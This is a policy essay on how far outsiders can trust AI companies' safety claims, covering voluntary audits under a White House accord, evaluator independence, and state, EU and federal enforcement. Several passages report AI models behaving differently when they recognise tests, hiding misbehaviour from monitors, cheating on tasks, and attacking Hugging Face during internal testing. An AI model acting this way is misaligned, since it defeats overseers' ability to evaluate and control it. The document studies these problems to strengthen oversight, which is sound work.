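Companies that are sincere about safety also dismiss people who leak secrets. Anthropic, which agreed that month to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, told its people not to share model designs because of the high risk of leaks. OpenAI's concern about its designs is therefore believable, though it doesn't show that these three people leaked them. Someone passing on secrets would use disappearing messages, but so would someone who feared retaliation for legitimate contacts.

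If a company seeking cover were twice as likely as a sincere one to dismiss three safety researchers in these circumstances, someone who had put the chance that OpenAI was sincere at 50% should lower it to 33%. If the three did leak designs, either kind of company would probably have dismissed them, and the dismissals would be almost no evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety. The public doesn't know which case applies, so it should change its view only modestly.

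Two earlier disputes make the company's account somewhat harder to accept. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Each dismissal may have its own explanation, and many dismissals at a large company go unreported. A fair comparison would need to include how OpenAI treats leakers who don't work on safety.

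OpenAI could strengthen its case without publishing any secrets by giving the three written reasons and letting someone independent examine the evidence. Its later conduct towards outsiders is also evidence, because the researchers feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI instead announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. So the feared withdrawal has not happened, but OpenAI still controls part of what outsiders may report.

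Whatever the motive, the dismissals make future evidence about OpenAI harder to interpret. Before October, silence from its safety researchers was mildly reassuring, but now they might be silent because they are afraid to speak rather than because they are satisfied.

### A sincere company can still be unsafe

If the public became 89% confident that each of six leading companies was sincere, the chance that all six were sincere would be only about 49%, assuming each company's sincerity is independent of the others'. Sincere companies can also be incompetent. Anthropic presumably did not want to train on its models' private reasoning, but it did so at least twice. A company can pass every test in the table below, delay releases at great expense and publish its failures, and still lack a method for keeping a much more capable model under control.

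| Test | Where to find the evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The company bore a cost | Release dates, cancelled models, lost sales | Strong if it had no commercial reason to do the same |
| A safety finding changed a decision | Dated internal plans, outside tests of the replacement model | Strong, but outsiders rarely see the original plan |
| It kept a rule that had started to bite | Old and new versions of the policy, set beside the test results of the time | Strong |
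| It stated rules in advance that it could fail | Safety frameworks and model reports | Moderate, and strong once a model has failed one |
| It disclosed unfavourable results | Safety and incident reports, compared with what victims and journalists found | Moderate, and strong if nobody else could have revealed them |
| It treats dissenters fairly | Exit agreements, legal records, accounts from several former employees | Moderate, because both sides often withhold facts |
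| Its lobbying matches its public statements | Letters to legislators, lobbying registers, donations, trade groups' positions | Moderate |
| Someone has the authority to stop a release | Company charters, and the record of what happened after someone used that authority | Weak on paper, strong after use |
| It gives staff and computing power to safety | Budgets, staff numbers, accounts from former employees | Weak unless an outsider can check what counts as safety |

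## Auditors that the company chooses

AI companies keep private some of the best evidence about their safety practices, such as dated launch plans and unpublished test results. An external auditor or evaluator, which checks a company's controls or tests its models, could examine this evidence and tell the public whether the company's own account is accurate. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that they would work with an external auditor or evaluator, which each company chooses for itself.

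### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI in general. The commitments take up a single page, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

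1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

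Banks and listed companies already have similar arrangements. According to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the principle is that managers shouldn't be the only people who judge whether their own controls work.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. It gives neither the auditor nor the committee the power to stop a release while the company fixes a problem. The National Law Review adds that the accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also provides for no common auditor and no single testing method.

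The biggest gap may be that anyone can be the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. The complaint is accurate, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

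The accord originally had no deadlines either. On December 3 the companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that the president set up in October to coordinate federal AI policy. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
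| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The deadlines are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also awkward, because companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes those standards as "internal", so a company could write the standard, choose the auditor and receive the report.

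Anthropic and OpenAI had each named several evaluators by mid-November, so they have little more to do to meet the first deadline for auditors. Their agreements with those evaluators show how wide a range of arrangements can be called "independent".

### The parts of independence

An auditor can be independent in one respect and not in another. Its independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who decides what it examines, how much it can see and who decides what to publish.

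| Part | What can go wrong if the company controls it |
|---|---|
| Selection | The company picks a lenient auditor and replaces a strict one |
| Payment | The auditor puts its future income at risk with every critical report |
| Scope | The auditor examines only what the company expects to pass |
| Access | The auditor has to rely on documents and staff that the company picked |
| Publication | Bad findings stay private, or come out after the model does |

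When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor can have a reason to be dishonest. The company's other forms of control over the audit limit what even an honest auditor can find out or tell people, so a report can be accurate and still mislead. Desai gives the example of an audit firm that agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

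### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how selection and payment affect auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this system in a two-year experiment with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Repeat measurements by independent staff at the same factories showed that the old system was largely corrupt. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

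The economists randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers re-measured a random sample of each auditor's readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one. The dishonesty therefore came mostly from the incentives rather than the auditors' character.

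The factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in the readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity and water.

The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the pay and the re-checks.

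### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that depends on the company for future work has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat, and probably a stronger one, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose an auditor earns the same amount from each client, has a 50% chance of losing a client after a critical report, and would lose all its clients if caught filing a false one. With ten clients, an honest critical report costs the auditor 5% of its income on average, so it earns more by being honest only if more than 5% of false reports are caught. With two clients, both figures rise to 25%. If somebody else assigns the auditors, an honest report costs them no income, and even a small chance of getting caught is enough to keep them honest.

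Audits of AI models might be easier to re-check than audits of factories in Gujarat. A factory's emissions change from hour to hour, but a company can save an exact copy of a model. A second evaluator can then run the first one's tests on that copy, although the accord doesn't provide for this.

Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise in different dangers. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure the same pollutants. A lottery might assign biologists to look for signs of sabotage. Over time, it would also give each evaluator the secrets of several rival companies. A common fund looks more practical. The six signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could pay into the fund and let an outside body choose among qualified evaluators.

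Two other differences matter more. In Gujarat the auditors compared a number with a legal limit, while an AI evaluator often has to judge whether a long argument about risk is convincing, so it is harder to prove that a lenient evaluator lied. The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could shut a factory down, while reports under the accord go to the company's own board. If AI companies copied the Gujarat reforms voluntarily, the public could expect more truthful reports but would have much less reason to expect risk to fall as pollution did.

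### How outsiders evaluate frontier models now

The evaluators fall into three broad groups: non-profits and research companies, government institutes, and commercial firms. The most ambitious arrangement so far is between Anthropic and METR. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* cited the accord and announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Sam Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

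The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who use them.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| Scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and safety practices | Apollo assesses four claims about whether models could secretly work against OpenAI |
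| Access | Six people have company computers, office space and the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | A team of six works inside OpenAI for four months with selected models and data, and talks to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact certain categories of information | Apollo will publish two reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can prove it independently |

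Anthropic's terms are better on access and publication. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But only METR has these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and in the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, need the company's approval to publish anything.

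OpenAI's programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chats and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint would probably stay silent, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

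The terms for redaction are better than these rules suggest. According to Apollo, OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions and report when OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and argues that the assessors are good choices and that nobody forced OpenAI to hire them, but that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. The claim that nobody forced OpenAI needs some qualification, because California sued the company in the same week over 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

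OpenAI also has a large say in what the assessors examine. In September it published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One of the principles would give the company time to fix problems before publication. This is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests are poor. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, though METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

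METR raises money from donors, so payment is less of a problem for it than for most evaluators. But AI companies have given METR access and tokens (the units of text in which they measure and bill the use of their models) for its research. A company could make METR's work harder by cutting these off, even if it had never paid METR a fee.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is closer to a supplier than to an auditor.

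Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with companies. Taxpayers fund these government institutes, which can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that a non-profit would never see. But a voluntary agreement still gives the company a say over the scope of the tests and what the testers can access, and a government may have its own reasons to want a model released or held back.

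Commercial firms have the most auditing experience, though little of it involves frontier models. They usually audit against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out the competence that certifying bodies need (Legara, 2026, *What boards should demand from AI*). Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures, but similar certification under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents.

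Large consultancies can also have other business with the companies they assess. Anthropic uses Accenture as an evaluator, and less than a year earlier the two had announced a partnership to sell AI services and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic's own criteria require an evaluator to be financially and operationally independent. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a clear interest in staying on good terms with it.

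Outside testing can cause accidents. ITPro reports that misconfigurations at Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What METR has found and what it could publish

In May 2026 METR showed that an evaluator can publish a result that the company it evaluates won't like. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little danger of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later METR measured a speed-up of roughly that kind at Anthropic.

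METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the November study of that speed-up, shows that a right to publish can be limited in practice. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, and METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Trusting METR is an improvement on trusting Anthropic, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust because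 no third party can check METR's reasoning against the full evidence.

METR's staff also have a lot to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security specialist said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but the specialist replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established procedure.

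The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was smaller still. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, from another non-profit, had two days at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Models that recognise tests

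In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An independent tester would have got the same false result as one paid by Volkswagen.

AI models can cause this problem even if the company doesn't intend it. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. If we pick one test record and one real record at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

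There is some evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often.

A model's ability to recognise tests could have a large effect on an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes that a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the auditor will see misbehaviour in only 1% of them. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this underestimate. METR broadly agreed that the risk of sabotage by several of Anthropic's Claude Opus models was low, but warned that the models' awareness of tests might weaken the assessment, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

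Auditors can partly get around models' ability to recognise tests by studying what models do in ordinary work. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, and METR will see records from training and from the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. Goodfire's methods examine the inside of the model, where it may be harder for a model to hide that it is pretending. All of this requires much deeper access than testing a finished model does. As models get better at recognising tests, auditors without such access will learn less and less about how models ordinarily behave, however independent the auditors are in other ways.

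### Whether voluntary audits are a good first step

The best argument for starting with voluntary audits is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it hopes to help establish some. A law written in 2024 might have required a set of tests on each finished model, and those tests would now miss much of what matters. Companies and evaluators are instead trying several arrangements at once, which people can compare. Non-profits have started to turn this experience into rules. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, which METR staff contributed to.

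The Cato Institute also sees an advantage in letting companies choose auditors who don't have a government licence, because a licensing system can be slow and restrictive. It argues that audit records would help a court decide, after an accident, whether a company was reckless or just unlucky. This seems right, provided the auditor checked the relevant area and kept the evidence.

Letting companies choose their auditors is harder to defend after Gujarat, where it produced false reports on a huge scale. METR's critical review shows that an auditor chosen by the company can still be honest, but METR has donors, a reputation to protect and no fee to lose. A firm that depends on audit fees would be under more pressure to please the company. Under the accord, a company that found METR too strict could replace it with such a firm and still keep its promise.

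A voluntary scheme could make that harder. When a listed American company changes the accountant that audits its books, it has to disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the former accountant. AI companies could adopt the same rule for their safety auditors now, and could also publish the contract terms on scope, access and redaction. Neither step would reveal a trade secret or delay a model, so companies would have little excuse for refusing.

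## Private rules backed by law

A law can make AI companies keep their promises, or accept outside checks, while leaving most of the technical detail to the companies or to private experts. Several American states and the European Union already have such laws, and some proposals go much further. These laws and proposals differ in who writes the rules, who checks whether a company follows them, and what a company loses by breaking them.

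### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models it uses only internally. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

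A company can rewrite its framework at any time, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while drafting the bill. If following its framework would delay a company's new model by 30 days, and the model earns $5 million a day, the company gains $150 million by breaking the framework. The fine wouldn't deter it, even if it were sure to be caught, unless the state could count more than 150 violations. The bad publicity from a violation probably deters companies more than the fine does.

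Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, and the Midas Project found no sign of the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous", and that high cybersecurity risk alone did not trigger the requirement.

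A company that writes its own rule can benefit from writing it vaguely. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that drafted it. Legislators could tell courts to read safety frameworks the same way, which would give companies a reason to write them precisely.

SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap that limits what the state can learn from near misses. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the attack on Hugging Face didn't count as one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require that death, injury or catastrophic harm has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke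 it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes similar duties and uses the same revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York can therefore update its requirements without passing another statute.

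Illinois passed a third law of this kind in July 2026. From 2028 it will require an outside auditor to check each year whether a large developer complies with its own framework. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* adds that the attorney general and the state's emergency agency will receive the full reports, while the public will see redacted summaries. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is fair when a framework's promises are vague, but companies can fix that by writing clearer ones.

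Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in those states can use their models. They therefore provide much better coverage than a voluntary accord, although a company with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to have a framework, even if its model is very capable.

The European Union gives companies less freedom to decide what their rules say. Its AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. Independent experts, advised by companies and others, drafted a code of practice that describes how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still show by other means that it complies with the act. The code's safety chapter calls for a safety framework,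 risk assessments, incident reports and, in most cases, outside evaluation.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit is $600 million, which is large enough to be comparable to the profit from an early release. The Commission gained this power over general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will use it.

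The American laws mainly improve compliance and coverage. They also improve durability slightly, because a company can't quietly drop a promise. They barely affect stringency, since a company that adopts a weak framework and follows it has obeyed the law. The EU code does more to raise stringency because outsiders listed what a good framework contains, though the company still judges much of its own risk.

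### Prosecuting broken promises as deception

Companies can also face legal action over promises that no law required them to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which generally means claims likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A company's public statements in effect become rules that the FTC can investigate it for breaking, and a court can decide whether the statements were deceptive.

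The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on incidents and safeguards, and for marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An investigator would need both to compare what the companies said with what they did.

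States have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of concealing ChatGPT's risks, and eight more states sued in October. California's suit, filed on November 16, matters most for self-regulation because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cites models that cheated on tasks, hid their misbehaviour from monitors and attacked other organisations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

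IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Both kinds of law are much older than SB 53. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices. No court has ruled on the claims.

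Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents, as they did with the tobacco companies, and these could show whether an AI company's staff believed its public promises.

The main objection to prosecuting broken promises is that companies will make fewer of them. Suppose a specific safety promise earns a company $20 million in goodwill. A careful company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking the promise by accident, while a careless one thinks it has a 90% chance of breaking it. If the authorities catch every breach, a penalty above about $22 million will deter the careless company from making the promise, and one above $200 million will deter the careful company too. A penalty between those figures makes promises more informative, because only careful companies make them.

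Vague promises also carry less legal risk for companies than specific ones. A court could test whether a company kept a commitment to pause at a stated threshold, but it could hardly test Anthropic's current statement that it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic said it dropped the firmer promise because of competition, not fear of lawsuits, so the change isn't evidence that the threat of prosecution has already made companies' promises vaguer. But companies do have an incentive to be vague, and it will grow if California wins.

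SB 53 deals with part of the problem by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework. It also exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, which protects a careful company that turns out to be wrong. Neither provision stops a company from filling its framework with promises too vague to break. Preventing that requires someone outside the company to set at least minimum standards for what the framework must contain.

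### A supervised industry body

American finance has combined private rules with public power since the 1930s. A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body with compulsory membership and binding rules, overseen by a government agency. The best known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which governs more than 3,000 firms that must join to trade securities for customers. Thomas puts FINRA's industry-funded budget at $1.3 billion, almost as much as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

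FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the treatment of customers, and the SEC can reject or change them. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first goes through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or ban them from the business for life. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

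Thomas proposes the same arrangement for frontier AI. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join an SRO. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing industry body, as the SRO. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and would lend safety staff to the committees that write the rules.

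Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing.

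In principle, this arrangement helps with all five tests of sufficiency. Compulsory membership widens coverage, and a company can't leave when the rules become burdensome. The agency can insist on stricter rules, inspectors check compliance, and the fast track for small changes lets tests keep up with new models. Suspension is also a better deterrent than a fixed fine, because its cost rises with the value of the model. Thirty days without a model that earns $5 million a day costs $150 million, the same amount the company in the earlier example gained by releasing its model a month early. Because Congress would authorise the cooperation, rivals could also agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law.

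In the early 1990s, FINRA's predecessor failed to stop dealers on the Nasdaq market from keeping the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The dealers, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, did this by avoiding the odd eighths. After the scandal broke in 1994, the SEC required more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

Oversight failed more seriously in the case of Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a trading firm that belonged to FINRA while secretly paying old investors with new investors' money. FINRA inspected the trading business, but the fraud was in the firm's investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business but also missed the fraud, despite repeated and detailed warnings. FINRA created a whistleblower office afterwards.

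Thomas rightly argues that Madoff could hide among thousands of firms, while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members to watch. But the limit on FINRA's authority seems a more useful lesson. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, which an AI body that could examine only released models could not have overseen. Its authority would have to cover training and internal use from the start.

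Having so few members also makes the body easier for the industry to capture. No single firm among FINRA's 3,000 has much effect on its income or its rules. In an AI body with 12 members, each would pay a large share of the budget and hold a seat on the board, so it would take at least 13 independent directors to outvote them. Thomas replies that technology companies already have enormous influence through private lobbying, and that an SRO would at least put their arguments on the public record. This is a reasonable argument for preferring an SRO to the present arrangements, but a weaker one for preferring it to an agency that writes the rules itself. Such an agency would, however, have more trouble hiring people who understand the models.

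An American SRO would also leave some developers out. Congress could require a foreign company to join before selling in the United States, but it couldn't stop people from downloading a foreign model whose weights are already public. Thomas says that a shared standard would keep any lab from losing out by investing in safety, but that holds only among the labs that Congress can regulate.

Thomas thinks Congress might accept the idea because it would give companies the single national standard they want in place of state laws, and give safety advocates the binding rules they want.

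### Licensed verifiers and private regulators

Legislators could also license several private bodies and let them compete. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea, which they call "regulatory markets". The government sets a target, such as a maximum level of risk. Private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply to the government for a licence. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements for them and inspect them. A regulator whose clients miss the government's target can lose its licence.

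Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper or better ways to measure danger, but it could also reward lenient ones. Pollution auditors in Gujarat also competed for clients, and they produced false readings. The scheme therefore depends on how well the government can detect bad regulators, and for catastrophic risks it has to detect them before their clients cause a catastrophe.

Thomas argues that officials would have to run their own tests to know whether a regulator's results were valid, which would duplicate the work they meant to delegate. But officials could re-check only a random sample of results, as in Gujarat's reformed system. The harder problem is that even checking a sample requires officials who can evaluate a frontier model.

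A related proposal would protect companies from lawsuits if they joined a government-certified private body. If one member had a serious safety failure, the body could lose its certification and every member its protection, which would give members a reason to watch one another. Thomas notes that the plan also allows bodies with only a few members, where peer pressure would be much weaker.

California has adopted a mild version. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, lets the state give official status to "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to use one, so the careless companies that most need an audit can skip it. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, as quoted in Mondaq's *California Establishes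 First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The only penalty for refusing an audit is therefore a possibly weaker defence in court.

A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, is stricter about auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits a company's compliance with the state's AI laws must register. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial interest is likely to impair their judgement. They also can't use anyone who was responsible for the matter being audited at the company within the past 12 months. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking these rules.

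Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom sped them up in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) and asked a four-member panel of experts, including Hadfield, for stronger measures. The panel's recommendations, published on November 18, would make much of the voluntary scheme compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists state-written baseline standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more advanced AI.

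The panel also suggested that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Other proposals would change SB 53 to give companies 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and to extend whistleblower protection to contractors, whom legislators had removed from the bill in 2025.

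These are recommendations, and the legislature doesn't return until December 7. If it adopted all of them, California would move some way from private rules towards direct regulation. Private experts would still do most of the testing, but the state would decide what counted as safe enough, a decision that SB 53 leaves to companies.

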